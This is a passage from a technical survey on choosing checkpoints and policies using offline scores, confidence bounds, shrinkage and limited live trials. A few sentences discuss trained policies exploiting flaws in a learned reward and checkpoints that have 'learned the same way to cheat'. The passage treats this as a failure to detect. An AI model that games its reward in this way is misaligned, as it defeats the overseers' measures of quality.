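| Commonsense (12) | Generated accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| | Checkpoint agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| | Validation likelihood | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

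Both rules that use generated answers improved with more validation data and did better than validation likelihood, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. A paper that compared its selection rule only with validation loss could therefore report an improvement of nearly a point that keeping the last checkpoint would also have given.

Chang and colleagues call the gains over the last checkpoint unresolved, because an interval that includes zero does not prove that two methods are equal. But the intervals also limit the plausible average gain to less than 0.4 points in both experiments, which is about five of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Looking for this gain with generated accuracy requires over 3,300 validation answers in a run with 11 checkpoints.

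The average hides differences between training set-ups. Choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy did better than choosing the last one in 9 of the 19 mathematics set-ups and worse in 10, while choosing by agreement did better in 12 and worse in 7. Some of this variation is chance, and nobody has shown how to tell beforehand which set-ups would benefit.

With only 32 validation examples, choosing by generated accuracy gave mathematics results 0.31 points below those of the last checkpoint, although the interval (−0.71 to 0.06) just includes zero. Small validation sets are too noisy for choosing between checkpoints. The typical gap between the best and worst checkpoints is 3.5 points. For a checkpoint that answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error is 7 points with 32 questions and still 2.3 points with 305. Comparing checkpoints on the same questions removes only some of this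 noise.

The mathematics validation sets contained several versions of some questions, so Chang and colleagues also built a set of 1,024 distinct questions and applied it to 12 of the existing runs. Selecting by generated accuracy then beat using the last checkpoint by 0.35 points. This is the paper's most encouraging result for selection, but also its least precise, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34.

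To measure how much a gain shrinks on new questions, they also took 75 runs, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. Its lead was 1.33 points on the half used for choosing and 0.05 on the other half, so almost the whole apparent gain was luck. Choosing the last checkpoint avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on the scores.

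### When to keep the last checkpoint

Several features of Chang and colleagues' runs favour the last checkpoint. The models learned from reference solutions instead of a reward they could exploit. The runs were short, at most 756 updates. The learning rate fell steadily, which reduces random movement of the weights near the end. The test questions also resembled the training questions. Where these conditions hold, the last checkpoint is a sound default, and an evaluator who wants to replace it should show a gain on questions not used to choose the replacement.

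The last checkpoint is a weaker default for a policy that acts over long episodes, as Mandlekar and colleagues found on robot tasks. An average of the late weights is a better starting point for such policies.

For a policy trained on a learned or imperfect reward, the clearest reason to reject the last checkpoint is that the training reward keeps rising while an independent score, such as human ratings of its answers, falls. The fall should continue over several checkpoints and exceed the usual variation between neighbouring checkpoints. A single clear case of the policy exploiting a flaw in the reward justifies a closer look, even if the average score has not moved.

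A KL divergence well beyond the peak in earlier runs, a sudden rise in unusual answers or a falling value curve is weaker evidence, but still a reason to collect independent scores before keeping the last checkpoint. If the evaluator cannot get them, it is safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the change, and the shape of the over-optimisation curve suggests leaving some margin.

Poor coverage can also be a reason against choosing the last checkpoint. If an early checkpoint has an estimated return of 60 from an effective sample of 200 episodes, and the last has an estimate of 70 from an effective sample of three, the early checkpoint's estimate is far better supported. The last checkpoint may still be better, but there is too little relevant logged data to establish that.

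Rising validation loss alone is not enough reason to reject the last checkpoint. In Chang and colleagues' runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss made the results worse, and Cowling's diffusion policies came closer to the demonstrator's actions while their loss rose. A one-point lead for an earlier checkpoint on the questions used to choose it is not enough either, because a lead that small can disappear on new questions.

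In reinforcement learning, checkpoint agreement will favour a checkpoint that cheats if most checkpoints in the run have learned the same way to cheat, because the most common answer will then be a cheating one. Chang and colleagues tested this rule only on supervised fine-tuning, where there was no reward to exploit.

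## Turning scores into a decision

The simplest rule is to deploy the checkpoint with the highest score. This rule favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by luck. It also picks a checkpoint even when the policy already in use is better than all of them.

### The best score is usually too good

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true value of 60, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 5 points. The highest estimate will average 67.7, which is 7.7 points too high. All ten checkpoints are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluator picks. But if the evaluator compares 67.7 with a current policy whose true value is 64 and replaces that policy, the switch loses 4 points.

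The overestimate averages 2.8 points with two candidates, 10.2 with thirty and 12.5 with a hundred. It is smaller when the candidates' errors are correlated, as they usually are for neighbouring checkpoints scored on the same log. A correlation of 0.75 would cut the 7.7 points to 3.8. But a shared error moves every estimate in the same direction, so it can still distort the comparison with a current policy whose value the evaluator knows from other data.

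Unequal standard errors also distort the choice. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but nine of their estimates have a standard error of 2 points and one has a standard error of 10. The noisy checkpoint gets the highest estimate 38% of the time, compared with 10% if all the standard errors were equal. With logged data, the noisy checkpoint is often a late one that has moved far from the behaviour policy.

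The most direct remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on data set aside for that purpose. This leaves less data for everything else. Splitting the scoring episodes in half raises a standard error of 5 points to 7.1 in each half.

*Shrinkage* needs no extra data. It moves each estimate towards the average of all the candidates, and moves the uncertain ones further:

$$\tilde J_i=\bar J+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(\hat J_i-\bar J),$$

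where $\hat J_i$ is the estimate for checkpoint $i$, $\sigma_i$ is its standard error, $\bar J$ is the average estimate, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values. If $\tau$ and $\sigma_i$ are both 5, the best of ten estimates lies 10.9 points above the average on average, and only half of that lead is real. The formula removes the other half. To get $\tau^2$, the evaluator can subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates, although with ten candidates the result is rough. If it comes out near zero, the scores say almost nothing about which checkpoint is better.

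The evaluator can also score fewer candidates. Liu and colleagues show that choosing among $N$ policies with $n$ episodes adds an error term of about $\sqrt{\log N/n}$, which they call negligible when $N$ is much smaller than $n$. That seems too optimistic, because the error of a single estimate also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so more episodes don't make the added term smaller by comparison. Keeping the overall chance of failure at 10% for ten candidates instead of one widens the error bound by about 41%. It is safest to cut the list before seeing any scores, for example by dropping every second checkpoint.

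### Choosing by a lower bound

A *lower confidence bound* is a value that the true value will probably exceed. If errors follow a bell curve, the one-sided 95% bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. Suppose the current policy is worth 55 and there are two candidates:

| Policy | Estimate | Standard error | 95% lower bound | Chance of being worse than 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 63 | 3 | 58.1 | 0.4% |
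| Candidate B | 66 | 8 | 52.8 | 8.5% |

The last column assumes nothing else is known about the candidates. B has the higher estimate and a 64% chance of being better than A, but choosing by the lower bound favours A. Shrinkage also favours A, since with an average of 55 and $\tau=5$ it lowers A's estimate to 60.9 and B's to 58.1. If single returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard errors correspond to effective sample sizes of about 44 for A and 6 for B.

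If B were the only candidate, the evaluator would keep the current policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm with this option built in. The user sets a performance floor and an acceptable probability of error, $\delta$. The algorithm returns either a policy or "No Solution Found", and it returns a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$.

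Testing several policies on the same data breaks this guarantee. With two policies and $\delta=5\%$, the chance that at least one bad policy passes can be as high as 10%. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing only one:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. On the search set, predict which policies would pass the test, and take the one with the highest estimated return. If none looks likely to pass, take the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
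3. Compute that policy's lower bound on the test set.
4. Return the policy if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise return nothing.

Someone who prefers to test every candidate on all the data can divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. In the example, with ten candidates, A's bound would be 55.3, just above the current policy. With twenty, it would be 54.6, and the current policy would stay in place.

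The bound can come from several methods. A *concentration inequality* makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but its bound is often very low. A *t-test* assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The *bootstrap* resamples the episodes thousands of times to see how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues tried all three on skewed data resembling reweighted returns, allowing each bound to fail 5% of the time. The concentration inequality never failed in 100,000 trials, so it was far too cautious. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, and the bootstrap failed about 5% of the time at every sample size. Only the concentration inequality gives a strict guarantee, and it holds only if the deployment setting still behaves as it did when the log was made.

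Repeating the procedure also weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper bounded the risk of ever accepting a bad policy over many rounds by $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. If a team reselects every month with $\delta=5\%$, the bound on its risk reaches 60% after a year, though the true risk may be lower.

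### When the current policy's value is uncertain too

The example treats the current policy's value as known. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a similar rule for a driving system, which replaces its policy only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. Both figures come from the same test data, so the current policy's estimate also has error, which the rule does not account for.

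Requiring the candidate's lower bound to exceed the current policy's *upper* bound is too strict. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) points out that when uncertainty is large, even the current policy may fail this test against itself. The paper instead proposes choosing the policy with the largest improvement over the current one that holds in every plausible version of the environment. The current policy's improvement over itself is always zero, so this method never chooses a policy that is worse in any of these versions.

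For a fixed set of checkpoints, the equivalent is to bound the difference between a candidate's value and the current policy's. Suppose the current policy's estimate of 55 has a standard error of 2. Its upper bound is 58.3, so candidate A, with a lower bound of 58.1, fails the stricter test. But the estimated difference is 8 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}=3.6$ if the errors are independent. The lower bound on the difference is 2.1 points, which is above zero, so A passes. If both estimates come from the same episodes, some of their errors may cancel. Resampling those episodes and recomputing the difference each time gives a standard error that accounts for this.

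### How much caution helps

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use lower bounds to choose a training recipe. They divide the log into 20 chunks. They train each recipe on the first chunk and score the result on the second, then train on the first two and score on the third, and so on. They combine the scores into one estimate with a standard error, pick the recipe with the highest lower bound, and retrain it on all the data.

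On a navigation task with 70 candidates, their estimates had a correlation of 0.895 with the true values, compared with 0.821 for FQE and 0.762 for self-normalised importance sampling. Of the four methods compared, only theirs picked the best candidate. However, it was also the only one that used a doubly robust estimator, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from caution and how much from better estimates.

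For $L$ candidates, each with an error rate of $\alpha$, the theoretical guarantee holds with probability at least $1-L\alpha$ in large samples. The experiments used 70 candidates and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, which makes this lower bound only 30%. The main version also assumes that every recipe would reach an optimal policy with enough data, so the choice between them would eventually stop mattering. Two refinements relax this assumption by dropping candidates whose confidence intervals are inconsistent with the others, but they performed about as well as the original.

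In tests on a two-choice gambling task and a simulated robot arm, Yang, Dai and colleagues found that ranking policies by a lower bound almost always did worse than ranking them by the mean or even by an upper bound. A lower bound penalises any policy the log has little data on, including good ones. That makes sense when a bad deployment would do serious harm, but much less so when the evaluator is choosing policies for a careful live test.

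### Choosing for a stated goal

Suppose three candidates have estimated values of 63 (standard error 3), 62 (standard error 1) and 60 (standard error 8). If one must be deployed immediately, the first has the highest expected value. If two can go into a live test that will reveal the better one, the first and third are the best pair, because the better of them will be worth 65.1 on average, compared with 63.8 for the first and second. The third candidate has the lowest estimate and by far the lowest lower bound, but it also has the best chance of being much better than expected.

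*BayesDICE*, the method that Yang, Dai and colleagues propose, makes this kind of calculation for any goal the evaluator can write down:

1. For each candidate, learn a probability distribution over the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ instead of a single best guess. Ratios get more probability if they imply visits to each situation that are consistent with the logged transitions.
2. Draw one version of the ratio, multiply it by the reward at each logged step and average. The result is one plausible value for the policy.
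3. Repeat this for every candidate many times, which gives many plausible sets of true values.
4. For each possible ranking, calculate how well it would do by the stated goal in each set, and choose the ranking with the best average.

The goal might be low regret@k or high *top-k precision*, the share of the $k$ truly best policies that make the shortlist. In Yang, Dai and colleagues' tests, rankings did best when the goal in step 4 matched the measure later used to evaluate them. Over 200 trials on each of four small tasks, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

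Step 4 requires a lot of computation if taken literally, since ten candidates have 3.6 million possible rankings. To choose a shortlist of three, the evaluator only has to compare 120 sets. More seriously, the method treats the candidates' errors as independent, which is a poor assumption for neighbouring checkpoints scored on one log. A simpler approach is to resample the held-out episodes, score every candidate on each resampled set, and use those scores in place of the draws in step 3. This preserves the correlation between candidates' errors but does not correct a biased estimator.

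### The risk in a shortlist

A shortlist can contain the best policy and still do damage during the live test if its other members are bad. Regret@k ignores this. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, borrow a measure from finance:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\text{best@}k-J(\pi_b)}{\text{std@}k},$$

where best@k is the true value of the best shortlisted policy, std@k is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist, and $J(\pi_b)$ is the value of the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy also counts as a candidate.

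In the invented run of six checkpoints, suppose the behaviour policy is worth 50 and ranks outside the top three on both scores. The three checkpoints with the highest training returns are worth 41, 54 and 63, and the three with the highest offline estimates are worth 61, 63 and 54. Both shortlists include the best checkpoint, so regret@3 is zero for both. But SharpeRatio@3 is 13/9.0 = 1.4 for training return and 13/3.9 = 3.4 for the offline estimate. The difference arises because only testing the first shortlist would expose users to a checkpoint worth 41.

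Kiyohara and colleagues give an example of two estimators with the same mean squared error, rank correlation and regret@1. One underestimates some good policies and the other overestimates some bad ones, so only the second one's shortlist includes bad policies. In their experiments on seven simulated tasks, the best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 usually differed from the best by regret@1. Part of that difference may arise because SharpeRatio@5 evaluates a shortlist of five policies, while regret@1 evaluates a single choice.

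The ratio penalises spread even when every policy on the shortlist is an improvement. A shortlist worth 52, 52 and 51 has a ratio of 4.2, higher than the 3.4 above, although it gains at most 2 points instead of 13. Anyone using the ratio should therefore look at the numerator and denominator separately. Calculating it also requires the policies' true values, so it is a tool for comparing estimators on benchmarks. For a real shortlist, an evaluator can exclude any candidate whose estimated chance of being worse than the current policy is above a set limit.

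### Why no selection rule works everywhere

Liu and colleagues prove that selection is no easier than evaluation in the worst case by turning a selection method into an evaluation method.

Suppose someone has a reliable selection method and wants to know the value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$. They add an imaginary first step to the environment, where the agent either takes a fixed reward $r$ and stops or continues with $\pi$. They then use the method to select between a candidate that takes the reward, which is worth exactly $r$, and one that continues, which is worth $J(\pi)$. The selection shows whether $J(\pi)$ is above or below $r$, within the method's tolerance.

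Repeating this with different payments narrows the range. If the policy is worth 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, payments of 50, 25, 37.5 and 43.75 place it between 37.5 and 43.75, and three more queries narrow the range to less than one point. Every query can use the same log, because the payment is imaginary and its records can be written without collecting new data. A selection method that needed little data in every environment would therefore give an evaluation method that did too, and no such evaluation method exists.

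A combination lock shows why evaluation can need so much data. Suppose the lock has $H$ steps and $A$ possible actions at each step. One action leads to the next step, and all the others lead to a dead end. The only reward comes after the last correct action. The evaluator wants to estimate the value of a policy that enters the correct combination, but the log contains no information about the final reward unless the behaviour policy also completed the combination. If the combination consists of the actions that the behaviour policy takes least often, this happens in at most one episode in $A^H$ on average.

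From this construction, Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of episodes that any sound selection method needs in the worst case:

$$\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted regret and the symbol $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least, apart from constants and logarithms". With two actions, 21 steps and a permitted regret of 0.1, this is about 100 million episodes. At 31 steps it is about 100 billion. A better behaviour policy does not help in general, because for every behaviour policy there is a lock that it rarely opens.

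The theorem says that some environments are this hard, not that most are. To do better, a method has to assume something that rules the lock out:

| Method | What the log must cover | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Every action the candidates might take | Weights stay moderate over a whole episode |
| FQE | The situations and actions of every candidate | The network can represent the candidates' values |
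| IBES and supervised Bellman validation | The same, plus those of an optimal policy | Some candidate's value function has a small Bellman error |
| BVFT | A stronger form of the same coverage | Some candidate's value function is nearly optimal |

The condition on weights matters because covering each action is not enough by itself. In a lock with two actions at each step, a behaviour policy that chooses between them with equal probability covers both actions everywhere but almost never opens the lock.

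### When the scores disagree

The scores have different units and different errors, so averaging them all into one number is usually a mistake. It is better to use each score for the task it suits, in three stages. The evaluator first screens out unacceptable candidates, then shortlists those with good estimates, and finally compares the remaining few more closely.

Suppose the current policy is worth 55, and the evaluator decided beforehand to require an effective sample size of at least 30:

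| Checkpoint | Safety tests | Effective sample size | Reweighted estimate (standard error) | FQE estimates over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Pass | 180 | 57 (1.5) | 56 to 58 |
| Q | Pass | 44 | 63 (3.0) | 60 to 64 |
| R | Pass | 40 | 62 (3.2) | 49 to 66 |
| S | Pass | 6 | 66 (8.2) | 61 to 75 |
| T | Fail | 60 | 68 (2.6) | 66 to 69 |

The screen removes T for failing the safety tests and S for its small effective sample size, although these two have the highest estimates. Of the other three, P would almost certainly not be a disaster, but it would gain only about 2 points. Q and R have similar reweighted estimates, but R's FQE estimate depends heavily on the random seed. Q is the best choice if a fresh estimate confirms that it is better than the current policy.

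When scores disagree, the right response depends on what they measure. Reweighting and FQE both estimate a checkpoint's return, so if they differ by much more than their estimated errors, at least one of them is wrong. The evaluator should look for the cause, such as a situation that the checkpoint reaches often but the log rarely contains. A disagreement between estimated return and human ratings may mean that the logged reward is wrong.

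Scores with different weaknesses work well in sequence, as with FQE followed by IBES. If the final comparison cannot separate the candidates, the evaluator should use a default chosen in advance. For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, that default can be the last checkpoint.

### Spending a few real trials well

A few trials in the real setting can be worth more than a better offline score. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* compared offline scores, including FQE, with random selection in simulated stock trading, city energy management and industrial control. No score was clearly best, and random selection was competitive in most cases. The paper therefore recommends reporting the expected value of the best policy found after trying $b$ of them. For policies drawn at random and sorted by value, from $v_1$ to $v_N$, this is

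$$\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\left[\left(\frac iN\right)^b-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

For the six invented checkpoints, the best one found by random trials is worth 51.5 on average with one trial, 56.7 with two and 59.1 with three, if each trial reveals a checkpoint's true value. So it takes two trials for that average to exceed the current policy's value of 55. Choosing by the offline estimate gave a checkpoint worth 61 without any trials, but nobody can know beforehand that an estimate will be this good.

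Active selection uses both sources of evidence. Konyushkova and colleagues treat the offline estimate as one noisy measurement of a policy's value and each real episode as another, and weight each by its precision. Suppose the offline estimate is 63 with a standard error of 8, and four real episodes average 50 with a standard error of 10. The combined estimate is

$$\frac{63/8^2+50/10^2}{1/8^2+1/10^2}=57.9,$$

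with a standard error of 6.2.

The method also assumes that policies that act alike earn similar returns. It measures the average distance between two policies' actions in the same logged situations, then uses these distances in a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby points have similar values. A good result for one checkpoint therefore raises the estimates for its neighbours, and a high estimate among mediocre neighbours shrinks towards theirs.

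For the next trial, the method picks the policy with the highest *upper* confidence bound. This is the opposite of the cautious rule for deployment, because a trial also provides information. An uncertain policy may be excellent, and if it is bad, the evaluator has lost only one episode.

Konyushkova and colleagues tested this method on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 or 200 candidate policies each. The method soon improved on the offline estimates alone. Running policies in turn without offline estimates did worse than using the estimates alone, at least for the numbers of trials they considered. Increasing the candidate set from 25 to 200 barely affected the method, because the additional policies behaved much like the existing ones. On a real robot that stacks objects, the method found a nearly optimal policy among 20 in the time the usual procedure takes to evaluate two, according to their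 2022 summary.

They also tried the Gaussian process on 69 checkpoints from their best stacking policy. It predicted the value of every checkpoint from full test results for 36 policies, and they then ran the five most promising checkpoints on the robot.

| Training step | Return on the robot |
|---|---|
| 1,003,000 (previous choice) | 24.59 |
| 841,000 | 25.58 |
| 983,000 | 25.81 |
| 1,143,000 | 25.33 |
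| 1,283,000 | 25.07 |
| 1,303,000 | 24.98 |

All five did better than the previous choice, by 1.55% to 4.95%. This is encouraging, but the gains are small and the published table has no standard errors. If all six checkpoints were equally good, the previous choice would still come last by chance one time in six. The 4.95% gain is probably too high because it is the largest of five noisy measurements.

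The method depends on reasonable offline scores. When Konyushkova and colleagues started it with poor scores, such as importance sampling estimates on these tasks, ignoring the scores could work better. The method also assumes that a bad policy is safe to run because the robot's safety controller would stop it. Without such a controller, the evaluator should limit the trials to candidates that have passed the safety screen, and should not use the method where a single bad episode could seriously hurt someone.

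### What to put in a selection report

A selection report should let another person repeat the choice and see how firmly the evidence supports it. It should contain:

- Every candidate, including those that failed the screen, with the training run and step it came from.
- The current policy, its estimated value and the standard error of that estimate.
- The selection rule, the date on which the team fixed it, and any later changes.
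- The source and size of the log, how the team split it, and each candidate's effective sample size or another measure of coverage.
- All the scores for all the candidates, with standard errors and the settings of each estimator.
- The chosen checkpoint's score on fresh data, and the estimated improvement over the current policy with its lower bound.
- What simpler rules would have chosen, such as keeping the last checkpoint.
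- The number of policies that anyone ran in the real setting before the choice, and for how many episodes.
- The known gaps, such as patient groups missing from the log or conditions that the simulator does not cover.
- The decision, including a decision to deploy nothing, and the results that would make the team go back to the previous policy.

The number of real trials affects what a result means, but it is easy to leave out. If someone ran twenty checkpoints on the robot before picking one, that is not successful offline selection, however good the offline scores were.

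After deployment, the team should record the return the policy actually earned. One result is weak evidence about the method, but after several releases the team can compare its estimates with the results and see whether its standard errors have been too small.
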